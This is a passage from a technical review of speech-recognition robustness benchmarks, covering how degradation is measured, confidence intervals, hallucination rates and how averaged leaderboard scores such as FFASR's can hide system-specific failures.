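| Explanation | Main type of error | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The system takes the gap for the end of speech | Deletions after the gap | Silence does more harm than noise, and filler after the speech does none |
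| The decoder writes likely text over non-speech | Insertions | Harm at any position, growing with added time, and much smaller for CTC models |
| The clip exceeds the processing window | Any | A jump when the whole clip passes the limit |
| The gap splits a word | Substitutions near the cut | Harm only inside words, with little effect of added time |
| Short clips inflate the rate | Any | Equal numbers of extra errors in short and long clips |

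The split-word explanation belongs in the table because of the only example of a noise-gap failure that Tay and colleagues give. In a news sentence, "Gaziantep" became "geyve tepe", which sounds like the original name and is not invented text.

The most informative comparison would be between Whisper large-v3 and Wang and colleagues' version with three retrained heads. They differ only in how those heads behave and are nearly equally accurate on clean speech. If noise gaps in conversation reduced the retrained version's accuracy far less, the main cause of Whisper's loss would be its decoder's tendency to produce text for non-speech. If both lost about the same accuracy, the main cause would be something else.

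Artificial gaps would still need to be compared with natural pauses. *HALAS* (2026) could be used for this because it has human labels for the hallucinations of seven recognisers on unprocessed recordings of company earnings calls. A tester could check whether the labelled hallucinations cluster around pauses, and whether the recognisers that hallucinate most around pauses also fail on inserted gaps.

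## Measuring what one factor costs

A paired test gives one error rate for the clean clips and another for each condition. Testers calculate the damage from these rates in several ways, and the choice of method can change which system or kind of speech looks more fragile. In the table, E₀ is the pooled error rate on the clean clips and E_L is the pooled rate on their copies at severity level L.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
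|---|---|---|
| Absolute degradation | E_L − E₀ | How many extra errors are there per hundred words spoken? |
| Relative degradation | E_L / E₀ | By what factor do the errors multiply? |
| Quality-normalised degradation | 100 · (E_L − E₀) / Q, where Q estimates how bad the audio sounds | Does the system make more errors than the drop in sound quality would suggest? |
| Crossing point | Lowest L at which E_L exceeds a chosen limit | How much of the factor can the system take? |
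| P90 utterance error | Error rate that 90% of utterances do not exceed | How badly does the system do on its worst tenth of utterances? |

### Extra points and multiples

Tay and colleagues report absolute degradation. By that measure, reverberation affected English conversation more than read speech. The average error rate rose from 19.9% to 31.9% on conversation (12.0 points) and from 4.1% to 9.5% on read speech (5.3 points before rounding). Read speech looks more fragile by relative degradation, because its error rate was multiplied by 2.3, compared with 1.6 for conversation.

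The same number of added errors produces a smaller multiple when the clean error rate is higher. If reverberation had also added 5.3 points to the error rate on conversation, the multiple there would have been 1.3. A multiple of 2.3 would have required an increase of 26 points.

Some of the errors on clean speech may also come from transcription conventions. Transcribers of conversation differ on whether to write down "um" and half-finished words, and a recogniser that follows a different convention from the reference transcript makes the same errors in every condition. Subtracting the clean error rate from the degraded one cancels these errors, but dividing one rate by the other doesn't. If conventions accounted for 5 of the 19.9 points, the other errors would have risen from 14.9% to 26.9%, or 1.8 times, while the difference would still be 12.0 points.

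The multiple for read speech also depends heavily on Nova 2, whose error rate rose from 6.0% to 31.0% with reverberation. Without Nova 2, the other six systems average 3.8% on clean speech and 5.9% with reverberation, a multiple of about 1.5. The published conversational results for each system are combined across languages, so the same correction isn't possible there. The evidence that read speech is relatively more fragile therefore comes mostly from Nova 2.

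The two measures can also rank systems differently. On read English, reverberation raised Qwen2-Audio's error rate from 5.8% to 9.5% and GPT-4o Transcribe's from 2.8% to 5.1%. Qwen2-Audio's rate rose by more points (3.7 against 2.3), but GPT-4o Transcribe's rose by a larger factor (1.8 against 1.6). Someone choosing between them for an echoing room can instead compare their error rates under reverberation, where GPT-4o Transcribe made fewer errors.

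Relative degradation becomes erratic when the clean error rate is close to zero. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 0.2% on older English speakers, so a condition that added one percentage point would multiply its errors by six. Absolute degradation is the safer default, and publishing E₀ and E_L beside it lets readers calculate the multiple.

### Allowing for how bad the audio sounds

Speech Robust Bench covers many kinds of damage, some much harsher than others, so Shah and colleagues divide each degradation by an estimate of difficulty, Q, before averaging. They borrow this method from robustness tests of image classifiers. They calculate Q from the scores of DNSMOS and PESQ, two programs that predict how people would rate a recording's quality. They reverse the sign so that worse audio scores higher, and rescale the scores to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. The factor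 of 100 in the formula above is inferred from their results. NVIDIA's Canary lost 205 points on accented Spanish, which became a normalised degradation of 700, so the divisor must have been about 0.29.

Within one condition, Q is the same for every system, so dividing by it cannot change their ranking. It matters only in averages over several conditions, where it gives more weight to errors on audio that still sounds good. The size of this effect depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 as the mean. A mild treble boost has a Q of 11.6 and the strongest white noise has 100.9, so an extra error under the treble boost counts 8.7 times as much as one under the noise. If Shah and colleagues had chosen a mean of 100, it would count 2.5 times as much.

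Q also follows severity poorly for room acoustics. Q is 50.3, 63.1, 68.3 and 68.0 for simulated rooms with average reverberation times of 0.27, 0.58, 0.99 and 1.33 seconds, so the two most reverberant levels count as almost equally difficult. For a single echo, Q falls from 54.1 to 50.6 as the delay grows from 125 milliseconds to one second. The two programs also sometimes disagree widely. Slightly slowed speech scores 17.6 (mild) with DNSMOS and 85.7 (severe) with PESQ, probably because PESQ compares a recording with its original moment by moment.

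A normalised score can help summarise many kinds of damage in one number. It is less useful for measuring how much reverberation harms recognition, because a change in the score may come from the recogniser or from Q.

### Severity curves and limits

A severity curve plots the error rate against the levels of one factor. It shows whether the errors build up steadily or stay low and then climb, which a single degradation figure cannot show. It also allows a tester to set a limit, say an error rate of 30%, and read off the severity at which the system passes it. If the limit falls between two tested levels, the usual method is to draw a straight line between them:

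crossing point = L₁ + (limit − E₁) / (E₂ − E₁) · (L₂ − L₁)

Saini and colleagues tested fifteen systems in three bands of signal-to-noise ratio. The average error rate was 20.5% in the middle band (8 to 12 dB) and 41.3% in the low band (−2 to 6 dB). Interpolating between the centres of these bands, 10 and 2 dB, gives an average error rate of 30% at about 6 dB. This estimate is rough because Saini and colleagues chose the bands to represent different listening situations, not to trace a curve.

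The point where a system's error rate passes 30% can lie outside the tested range. In the middle band, the highest error rate among the fifteen systems was 29.5%, so none had passed 30%. In the low band, the lowest rate was 28.4%, so at least one system had still not passed it. For that system, a tester can say only that the crossing point lies beyond the tested range.

Crossing points are in units a designer can use, such as metres or seconds, but they depend on the limit and on how well the system does on clean speech. With a limit of 25%, the average recogniser in WildASR is only 5 points below the limit on English conversation before any room effect is added, so even a mild room may push it over. Limiting the increase in error over clean speech instead separates the effect of the room from the difficulty of the speech.

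### The worst tenth of utterances

The P90 (90th percentile) utterance error is the error rate that 90% of utterances do not exceed, where each utterance's rate is its edits divided by its words. Tay and colleagues plot the P90 and the pooled error rate for Qwen2-Audio on read English and Chinese as reverberation increases. The pooled rate grew gradually, while the P90 rose faster and the utterances' rates spread further apart. For a voice assistant, this can mean that most requests still work but a growing minority fail badly.

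The worst utterances probably deteriorate first because they are already closer to failing. A clearly spoken sentence with common words can lose several consonants and remain recognisable, because the decoder can fill in the rest. The decoder has too little information to do this when a talker mumbles a sentence with an unfamiliar name. One wrong word can lead to others, since the decoder bases each word partly on the ones before it. Tay and colleagues did not test this explanation.

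The P90 can also rise by more points than the pooled rate simply because it starts higher. Suppose the pooled rate is 6%, the P90 is 20%, and reverberation doubles the errors in every utterance. The pooled rate rises by 6 points and the P90 by 20, although the worst utterances got worse by the same proportion as the rest. To show that the tail is growing heavier, a tester has to compare the relative increases as well as the increases in points.

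The P90 can jump without any sudden change in the system. In the following example, all utterances have the same length, most have an error rate of 5%, and the rest fail with an error rate of 50%.

| Share of utterances that fail | Pooled error rate | P90 utterance error |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.8% | 5% |
| 8% | 8.6% | 5% |
| 16% | 12.2% | 50% |

The share of failures doubles at each step, and the pooled rate climbs smoothly. The P90 stays at 5% until more than a tenth of the utterances fail, then jumps to 50%. A system that fails completely on 8% of requests would look stable by P90. Reporting the share of utterances above some error rate, such as 50%, avoids this problem.

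### Finding the elbow

Tay and colleagues define the P90 elbow as the severity level at which the P90 curve starts to grow faster. They suggest using it as a threshold for instability, beyond which a product might refuse to transcribe. They report finding it with knee-detection methods but don't name them.

In the terminology of *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (2024), a curve has a knee where it bends downwards and an elbow where it bends upwards. A widely used method, Kneedle, comes from Satopa, Albrecht and colleagues, in *Finding a "Kneedle" in a Haystack*. To find the elbow of a rising curve, it works roughly like this:

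1. It fits a smooth curve to the measurements.
2. It rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1.
3. It draws a straight line from the first point to the last and measures how far the curve lies below it.
4. It picks the point where this distance is greatest, provided that the distance then shrinks by enough to rule out a small wobble.

If the curve has only WildASR's three reverberation times (0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds), the only possible elbow is at 0.8 seconds, because the other two points are the ends of the straight line. Any curve that bends upwards has its elbow there, whether the P90 rises sharply after 0.8 seconds or only slightly faster than before. Fitting a smooth curve through the three points adds no information about what happens between them.

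Whether there is an elbow at all can depend on how the tester spaces the horizontal axis. Suppose the P90 is 15%, 25% and 40% at reverberation times of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. On an axis in seconds, the P90 rises 10 points over the first 0.4 seconds and 15 points over the next 0.8, so the curve flattens and has no elbow. But each time is double the one before, so a tester could reasonably space them evenly. The curve then gets steeper at 0.8 seconds and has an elbow there.

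Knee-detection software also has settings that are hard to satisfy with only three points. *Parameter Examples*, in the documentation for kneed, a Python package that implements Kneedle, describes the sensitivity setting as the number of flat points one expects to see before declaring a knee. kneed's *API Reference* gives a default of 1, and larger values make detection more conservative.

An elbow from three levels is therefore weak evidence of a threshold. Resampling the utterances and recalculating would not reveal this weakness, because the answer would nearly always be 0.8 seconds again. Testing more levels, perhaps ten between 0.2 and 2 seconds, would show whether the elbow stays in place when one level is left out. Even a well-measured elbow marks only a change of slope, and the P90 may already be unacceptable before it or still harmless after it. A product's limit should therefore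 come from the error rate its users can tolerate.

### How certain the figures are

A different set of test sentences would have given a somewhat different degradation, and a 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true degradation.

Pairing makes the interval narrower because an utterance that is hard on the clean clip tends to be hard on the degraded one too. Let s₀ and s_L be the standard deviations of the utterances' error rates in the two conditions, and r the correlation between them. The standard deviation of the paired difference is

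s_d = √(s₀² + s_L² − 2 · r · s₀ · s_L)

With standard deviations of 15 and 20 points and a correlation of 0.8, s_d is 12 points. Without pairing, the correlation is zero and s_d is 25 points. For the 647 utterances behind WildASR's public English clips, the interval is about ±0.9 points with pairing and ±1.9 without it. An unpaired test would need more than four times as many utterances for the same precision. Pairing helps less when the audio is severely damaged, because a transcript unrelated to the audio no longer resembles the clean one, and the correlation falls.

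These figures treat every utterance as equally long and independent of the others. The bootstrap drops the first assumption and can relax the second. It draws utterances at random from the test set, with some appearing twice and others not at all, and recalculates the degradation each time. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, show why the tester should often draw whole groups instead. They compare two recognisers on the same clips, but the method works equally well for one recogniser on clean and degraded clips:

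1. For each utterance, record the number of words, the edits on the clean clip and the edits on the degraded clip.
2. Group the utterances into blocks, for example one for each talker.
3. Draw as many blocks as there are, with replacement, and keep all the utterances in each block drawn.
4. Add up the extra edits in the sample and divide by its number of words.
5. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the interval.

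The bootstrap keeps the clean and degraded results for each utterance together. It draws by talker because a recogniser that does poorly on someone's voice does poorly on all of that person's sentences. In a simulation by Liu and Peng with blocks of thirty utterances and a correlation of 0.2 within each block, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value 54.4% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the blockwise version, which resamples whole blocks. On real meeting recordings, the blockwise interval was about twice as wide as the ordinary one.

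WildASR needs blocks for another reason, because its degraded clips repeat the same utterances. Resampling the reverberation clips as if they were independent could make the interval up to 1.7 times too narrow. Each block should contain all versions of an utterance and, where talker labels exist, all utterances of a talker. If the groups are unknown, the method in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) estimates them from the data. It gives intervals for both relative and absolute differences.

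The benchmark of Saini and colleagues has only fifteen talkers, so resampling by talker gives only fifteen blocks, and confidence intervals from so few blocks are often too narrow. The talkers also read from the same list of prompts, so a difficult sentence affects several blocks at once. Adding more renderings of the same voices would not solve either problem.

Saini and colleagues publish a different kind of interval. For talkers who move while speaking, they report an average penalty of 2.7 points in the middle noise band, with an interval from 2.2 to 3.2. They calculate it from the spread across systems (mean ± 1.96 · SD / √15) and state that it is not a bootstrap over utterances. The interval therefore shows how much the average might change with another fifteen similar systems on the same clips, but not with other talkers or rooms. If one talker were unusually hard to follow when moving,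 all fifteen systems could show an inflated penalty and the interval would still be narrow.

It also does not describe any one system, since the individual penalties ranged from 1.2 to 4.7 points. The systems are not a random sample either, because Saini and colleagues chose the leading fifteen of 24, and related models probably share weaknesses. Judging whether a particular recogniser copes with a moving talker requires an interval calculated over talkers for that recogniser.

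### Errors that change what was said

Two transcripts with similar word error rates can differ greatly in how misleading they are. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from home recordings. One recogniser turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", a 75% error rate. Another turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you", a 100% error rate. Human reviewers called only the second a hallucination.

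To count such cases, Atwany and colleagues define the hallucination error rate:

HER = number of transcripts with a hallucination / number of all transcripts

A language model, GPT-4o mini, compares each transcript with the reference and labels it as containing a hallucination, another kind of error or no error. The increase in hallucination error rate (HER) from clean to degraded clips measures damage in the same way as absolute degradation. Across twenty recognisers, artificial changes such as white noise, pitch shifts and time stretching raised the HER.

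Tay and colleagues calculated the HER for WildASR's short, cut-off and mixed-language clips. For the mixed-language clips they used the mixed error rate, which counts English words and Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters together. The table shows some of the results.

| Recogniser and clips | Word, character or mixed error rate | Hallucination error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2, Chinese mixed with English | 33.7% | 68.4% |
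| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chinese mixed with English | 20.7% | 7.0% |
| Whisper large-v3, short Japanese clips | 154.1% | 9.4% |

A HER of 68.4% can occur with a mixed error rate of 33.7% because HER measures the share of transcripts judged to contain hallucinations, while the mixed error rate measures edits per word or character. Nova 2 made 1.6 times as many errors per word or character as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the judge found hallucinations in nearly ten times as many of its transcripts. Whisper shows the opposite pattern on short Japanese clips, with a very high error rate but few transcripts judged to be hallucinations. A small number of very long transcripts would produce this combination.

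GPT-4o mini compares the two texts without the recording, so the HER may include misheard words that only look invented. Tay and colleagues note that recognisers often transcribe foreign words as similar-sounding nonsense in the main language. Some of Nova 2's 68.4% could therefore be misheard English.

The check against human judgement is also limited. Atwany and colleagues had people review 500 transcripts, all with error rates above 60%, but the HER is most valuable for fluent transcripts with few errors, where a single word reverses the meaning. Changing "no I can" to "no I can't" gives an error rate of only 33%, so the check would have excluded it.

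Tay and colleagues do not report the HER for reverberation, distance or noise gaps. The HER would be especially useful for noise gaps in conversation, because it would show how many transcripts contain invented text.

### The same request in ten wordings

Across ten wordings of one instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results varied most on Chinese children's speech, with a standard deviation of 46.1 points. The wordings differed only in style. One read "In english, transcribe the audio. Provide only the transcript", while another began by telling the model it was an ASR engine.

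Just one of the ten wordings could cause such a large standard deviation, for example if its error rate were about 200% and the other nine were near 50%. The children's clips average only three seconds, so a handful of runaway transcripts could produce such a rate. The median and range across wordings would show whether the model is generally unstable or performs badly with one phrase, and repeating the same wording several times would show how much of the spread comes from randomness in decoding.

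The test used groups of speakers and had no clean versions of the same clips, so it shows that prompt wording changes the error rate but not whether it changes the degradation. If a wording adds 5 points on both clean and echoing clips, the difference between them stays the same. If it makes the model more likely to output text when the audio is unclear, it will add errors mainly in the echoing room. To find out, a tester could run all the clean and degraded clips with each of the ten wordings, calculate the degradation for each wording, and report the spread of the ten results next to the interval over speakers.

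## What average scores hide

Benchmarks average error rates over conditions to rank systems, and over systems to describe how harmful a condition is. Both averages can mislead. Tay and colleagues and Saini and colleagues want testers to report each factor separately, and their combined case rests on three premises:

1. Error rates on clean speech, or averaged over ordinary test sets, barely separate the best current systems.
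2. Systems differ in which factor breaks them.
3. These differences are large and stable enough to act on.

If all three are true, a buyer who sees only an average will sometimes choose a system that fails in the conditions where it will be used. The evidence is strong for some parts of this argument and limited for others.

### How FFASR is built

The best evidence on clean speech comes from FFASR (far-field ASR), a public leaderboard. Treble Technologies (2026), which makes room-acoustics software, announced it with Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, ahead of a webinar on 11 June 2026. Treble has a commercial interest in showing that rooms matter and that its simulations are realistic, and seven of the eight people who wrote the September paper work there.

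The fifteen talkers produced 1,200 recordings in the anechoic chamber. One annotator listened to all of them and discarded 311 for mispronunciations, missing words or recording faults, which left 889. Thirteen of the talkers are not native speakers of English. A program then makes each far-field clip as follows:

1. It draws one or two interfering sounds from a pool of noise recordings. A stored random seed lets it repeat the same draw in other conditions.
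2. It picks one of 14 simulated furnished rooms, such as a living room, classroom or restaurant, and places the talker, the noise sources and the microphone in it.
3. It convolves the speech and each noise with the room impulse response for its own position, and adds the results.
4. It imitates a cheap device by removing frequencies below 70 Hz and adding faint steady noise.
5. It measures the SNR of the result and sorts the clip into the high band (14 dB or more), the middle band (8 to 12 dB) or the low band (−2 to 6 dB). It throws away clips that fall between the bands.

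The simulator is more elaborate than the image-source method. Below 2,000 Hz it solves the equations for sound waves, so it models sound bending around furniture, and above that it uses simpler geometric methods.

Treble runs submitted models on its own rented hardware to keep the test audio private. It does not accept commercial systems that are reachable only over the internet, because testing them would mean sending the recordings to another company.

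Four of FFASR's nine conditions determine the ranking, and the table gives the results of the fifteen leading systems on those four. The other five cover moving talkers, who add 1.3 to 2.7 points on average, and a comparison of one real office with its simulation.

| Condition | Clips | Mean word error rate | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-field (dry speech) | 889 | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 1.4 |
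| High SNR | 1,746 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% | 2.3 |
| Middle SNR | 1,938 | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% | 2.1 |
| Low SNR | 1,647 | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% | 2.0 |

### How much clean speech separates systems

The gap in error rate between the best and worst systems grows from 1.6 points on near-field speech to 28.6 points in the low band. Much of that growth comes from higher error rates overall. The ratio of the worst system's error rate to the best's rises from 1.4 on near-field speech to 2.3 in the high band, then stays about the same. A room with quiet background noise is therefore enough to bring out the relative differences between these systems, and louder noise raises all their error rates without widening those differences.

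Saini and colleagues do not explain how they picked the fifteen leading systems out of 24. Any group of leaders will look more alike than the full set, but this is unlikely to explain the narrow near-field range. If the selection was based on the leaderboard's own average, which depends mostly on the noisy conditions, it would have narrowed the far-field results more than the near-field ones.

Compressed models account for part of the spread. Distilled versions of Whisper, trained to imitate a larger model, and the smallest versions of NVIDIA's Canary perform about as well as the others near-field but fall furthest behind in the low band. Large speech language models and well-trained transducers degrade less. Saini and colleagues found that in the low band, the two smallest Whisper models output repeated phrases or invented sentences when nobody was speaking. They add that better-trained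 small models might not behave this way.

Averages over ordinary test sets are also a poor way to tell the leading systems apart. Cohere (2026) reproduces the Open ASR Leaderboard's English results of 26 March 2026 in the documentation for its own recogniser, Cohere Transcribe, which ranked first. Four of the top six systems in the table had the lowest error rate on at least one of the eight test sets. Cohere Transcribe had the lowest rate of the six on the AMI meeting recordings (8.15%) but the highest on the Earnings22 earnings calls (10.84%).

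The order depends heavily on that one collection of meetings. Without AMI, the averages are:

| Recogniser | Average over eight sets | Average without AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 5.03% |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47% | 4.82% |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 5.52% | 5.10% |
| NVIDIA Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 4.98% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.76% | 5.07% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 4.97% |

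The first system drops to fourth place and the sixth rises to second. These collections differ in vocabulary, speaking style and microphones at once, so a buyer cannot tell from the table why Cohere Transcribe does well on meetings. The table also doesn't show that the model tends to transcribe sounds that are not speech, a weakness Cohere itself describes. Cohere advises users to filter out such sounds first. Srivastav and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier benchmarks that no model is best at everything and no single data set is sufficient.

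Real recordings also suggest that models with similar error rates on a close microphone can differ on a distant one. The AMI meetings were recorded through headsets and distant microphones at the same time. *Beyond the Lab* (Pind, 2026) reports that George Saon of IBM found error rates about 2.5 to 4 times higher on the distant microphones than on the close ones, depending on the model. Two models that both have an 8% error rate through a headset could therefore have rates of 20% and 32% on a distant microphone. Pind is Treble's chief executive and gives no figures for individual models, so this is weaker evidence than a published table would be.

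### What else changes between FFASR's conditions

The mean error rate rises by 5.7 points from near-field speech to the high band, but that step adds a room, one or two interfering sounds, the device's noise and its filter. Saini and colleagues describe each condition as changing a single acoustic factor, so that a difference in error rate between two conditions can be attributed to it, but this step changes several. To divide the 5.7 points among them, a tester would need clips with the room alone and clips with the noise alone.

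The far-field clips probably also contain more time without speech. A full run transcribes 54.9 hours of audio in 15,637 clips, so a far-field clip lasts about 13 seconds on average. In the moving-talker scenes, a 15-second clip has about 6 seconds of speech. If the static clips are similar, around half of each one contains only background noise. The small Whisper models invented sentences during stretches like these. It is unclear whether the near-field clips have the same pauses.

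The program sorts clips into noise bands by SNR after making them. The published procedure does not include adjusting the noise in a scene to place it in all three bands, so each scene seems to end up in only one. If so, comparing the bands is a form of slicing, and other factors related to the measured SNR can differ between them.

Distance is one such property. Take a room of 128.5 cubic metres with a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds, which are the averages for FFASR's rooms. Its critical distance is 0.83 metres. Saini and colleagues count reflections as part of the speech when they measure SNR, so the speech level at a distance d, relative to the reflections alone, is

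level = 10 log₁₀ (1 + (0.83 / d)²) dB

The speech level falls from 5.8 dB when the talker is half a metre away to 0.2 dB at 4 metres. With the same noise, a clip that has an SNR of 15 dB at half a metre has 9.4 dB at 4 metres, and moves from the high band to the middle band. Its early-to-late ratio, C50, also falls, from 10.4 to 3.6 dB. The middle band may therefore contain more distant and more reverberant speech than the high band, and reverberation may cause part of the 10.4-point rise in error rate between them.

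Saini and colleagues report distance and C50 for the whole collection but not for each band, so the size of this effect is unknown. They recognise a similar problem when a talker moves, because the scene can then change band. A tester could avoid the first problem by rendering each scene once and then scaling its noise to three exact SNRs, which would keep the distances, rooms and words identical in every band.

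Models with similar near-field scores can still perform very differently in the far field. But a developer who wants to repair a fragile model has to decide whether to train it on more noise or more reverberation, and FFASR's four ranking conditions cannot show which it needs.

### Which factor breaks which system

WildASR separates more factors. Tay and colleagues warn that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rises from 3.8% on clean read speech to 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps. Both figures are averages over four languages, and the comparison changes the type of speech as well as adding the gaps. On read speech, noise gaps raised Gemini 3 Pro's average only to 6.5%. The seven systems average 18.4% on clean conversation, so if Gemini 3 Pro is typical, the gaps added about 43 percentage points there. That loss is still very large, but it depends on the combination of gaps and conversation.

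Comparing systems on the same sentences is a better test of the second premise. The next table gives their word error rates on read English. G.711 is the landline telephone codec.

| Recogniser | Clean | Clipping | Distance | G.711 | Noise gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8% | 5.7% | 5.1% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.8% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 7.9% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
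| Scribe V1 | 3.6% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 4.2% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.8% | 12.6% | 8.9% | 48.3% | 9.8% |
| Nova 2 | 6.0% | 60.4% | 71.0% | 6.6% | 8.2% |

Scribe V1 has the lowest error rate under clipping and the highest with noise gaps. Nova 2 handles telephone audio but fails when the microphone is far away, while Qwen2-Audio does the reverse. These two systems also have the highest error rates on clean audio, so clean scores could have helped predict that both would struggle, but not which condition would cause each one to fail.

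For Chinese read speech, someone who needs a model they can run on their own computers would have to choose between Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio. Whisper has the lower character error rate on clean speech (7.5% against 9.1%), on both telephone codecs and with noise gaps (10.8% against 16.6%). Qwen2-Audio has the lower rate with reverberation (11.1% against 13.1%), microphone distance and clipping.

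A buyer who can use any of the seven has an easier choice, because Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest error rate, or ties for it, in 20 of the 24 combinations of language and degraded condition on read speech. In two of the four exceptions, it trails by less than half a percentage point. The other two are noise gaps in Chinese, where its error rate is 11.9% against 7.6% for GPT-4o Transcribe, and in Japanese, where it is 6.6% against 3.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On this evidence, systems differ greatly in which conditions hurt their accuracy, but the best system on average is usually the best on each acoustic factor too. Accents produce a much larger reversal. On regional Mandarin, Gemini 3 Pro has an error rate of 62.5% and Qwen2-Audio 7.5%.

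### How one system can make the average

Tay and colleagues summarise each factor by its average effect on the seven systems. On read English, microphone distance was the most harmful factor, adding an average of 11.7 points to the error rate. But the seven increases add up to 82.0 points, and Nova 2 accounts for 65.0 of them. The other six systems' error rates rose by an average of 2.8 points, so 11.7 is far too high an estimate for any of them.

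The other conditions have outliers as well. This table shows the points that each condition added on read English.

| Condition | Mean of seven | Median | Largest increase | Mean of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 11.7 | 2.9 | Nova 2, 65.0 | 2.8 |
| Clipping | 11.5 | 4.3 | Nova 2, 54.4 | 4.4 |
| G.711 codec | 6.3 | 0.6 | Qwen2-Audio, 42.5 | 0.3 |
| Reverberation | 5.3 | 2.3 | Nova 2, 25.0 | 2.1 |
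| Noise gaps | 2.5 | 1.6 | Scribe V1, 7.7 | 1.7 |
| GSM codec | 1.1 | 0.7 | Qwen2-Audio, 3.0 | 0.8 |

The landline codec is the third most harmful condition by the mean but the least harmful by the median. The median describes a typical system better, but it completely hides Nova 2's 65 points, which matter more than anything else in the table to a company that already uses that system. Replacing one average with six is therefore only a partial remedy, because the argument for separating factors applies equally to separating systems.

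### Which differences are stable

A large difference in average scores can come from a few odd transcripts. WildASR applies the same settings to different sentences in four languages, so readers can check whether a system's weakness recurs across languages.

| Recogniser and condition | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2, clipping | 54.4 | 32.5 | 25.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio, G.711 | 42.5 | −0.3 | 4.4 | 18.2 |

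Nova 2 lost more than any other system under clipping in all four languages. Scribe V1 lost the most of the seven systems with noise gaps in every language except Korean. A developer could act on both results. Qwen2-Audio's trouble with G.711 nearly disappeared in Chinese, and in English the GSM codec, which compresses speech much more heavily, added only 3.0 points.

Five transcripts that repeated themselves up to the output limit would be enough to explain this pattern, because the read English test has roughly 16,000 words and an increase of 42.5 points is about 6,900 extra errors. The failures that Tay and colleagues list include a telephone clip that an unnamed system transcribed partly as a string of "[sigh]" tags. If repetition is the cause, Qwen2-Audio may recognize landline speech well and need only a rule that stops it from repeating. Counting the failed transcripts and running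 the test again with randomness off would show whether this is the case.

The number of comparisons also creates a risk of false positives. Seven systems, six conditions and four languages give 168 results for read speech alone. If no condition had any effect, about eight of them would still appear significant at the usual 5% level. A strict correction divides the 5% by the number of results. In the earlier example of a paired test on 647 utterances, this would widen the margin of error from ±0.9 to ±1.7 points. The effects of clipping on Nova 2 and of noise gaps on Scribe V1 still far exceed that margin in every language. Under clipping in English, Gemini 3 Pro trails Scribe V1 by 0.1 points, which is too small a difference to justify ranking the two on that condition.

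Repeating the results on another benchmark would be more convincing, but FFASR's rules exclude systems that are available only as online services. That rules out most of these systems (Nova 2, Scribe V1, GPT-4o Transcribe and both versions of Gemini), so nobody can use FFASR to check whether Nova 2's accuracy also collapses in Treble's simulated rooms.

### The case for a single ranking

Buyers usually have to choose one system, which is hard to do from a table of 168 error rates. The Open ASR Leaderboard ranks models by their average error rate, and FFASR ranks them by the plain average across its four main conditions. An average also gives developers a clear target and varies less by chance than any single error rate in the table.

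There is nothing wrong with an average as such. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of a user's words spoken in each condition, and E₁, E₂ and so on are the error rates there, then

expected error rate = w₁ · E₁ + w₂ · E₂ + …

An average error rate is what a buyer wants to know if every error matters equally. FFASR gives each of its four conditions a weight of one quarter, but the low band accounts for 54% of the average error rate and near-field speech for 6%. The best and worst of the fifteen systems differ by 1.6 points on near-field speech, which can shift the average by only 0.4 points, and by 28.6 points in the low band, which can shift it by 7.2. FFASR's ranking therefore mostly reflects how well systems cope with loud noise, so it is more useful for choosing a smart speaker for a busy kitchen than a dictation program. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that other conditions would generally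 produce a different ranking.

For read English, weighting all conditions equally can lead to the wrong choice of model. Averaged over clean speech and the six degraded conditions, Qwen2-Audio has an error rate of 14.8% and Nova 2 has 27.3%. But for a call centre that receives 80% of its speech through G.711 and 20% through GSM, the weighted error rate is 40.4% for Qwen2-Audio and 6.9% for Nova 2, assuming the G.711 result holds up when repeated. Tay and colleagues published the separate results, so readers can weight them to match their own conditions, which they couldn't do with only the average.

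An average weighted by use can still hide severe failures in rare conditions. If 2% of requests come from across a large room, Nova 2's 71% error rate there adds only 1.4 points to its weighted average, although most of those requests would fail. A buyer can avoid this by first excluding systems whose error rate exceeds a ceiling, such as 15%, in any condition that matters, and then ranking the rest by weighted average. In read English, this rule would exclude Nova 2 and Qwen2-Audio and leave five systems.

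The live version of FFASR has moved some way towards this. Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard* now has a colour-coded chart of every model's error rate in each condition and an animation of how the models' ranking changes from the easiest condition to the hardest. A moderator also approves each new submission before it runs.

The test behind the ranking may have changed too. *FFASR Leaderboard*, a summary of the June announcement, lists up to three noise sources and rooms of 20 to 470 cubic metres. The September paper uses at most two noise sources. Its text gives room volumes of 53 to 367 cubic metres, but its table of statistics lists a smallest room of 17.47. If Treble changed the test between June and September, a model's scores from the two dates are not comparable unless Treble reran the model.

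## Combined degradations and real rooms

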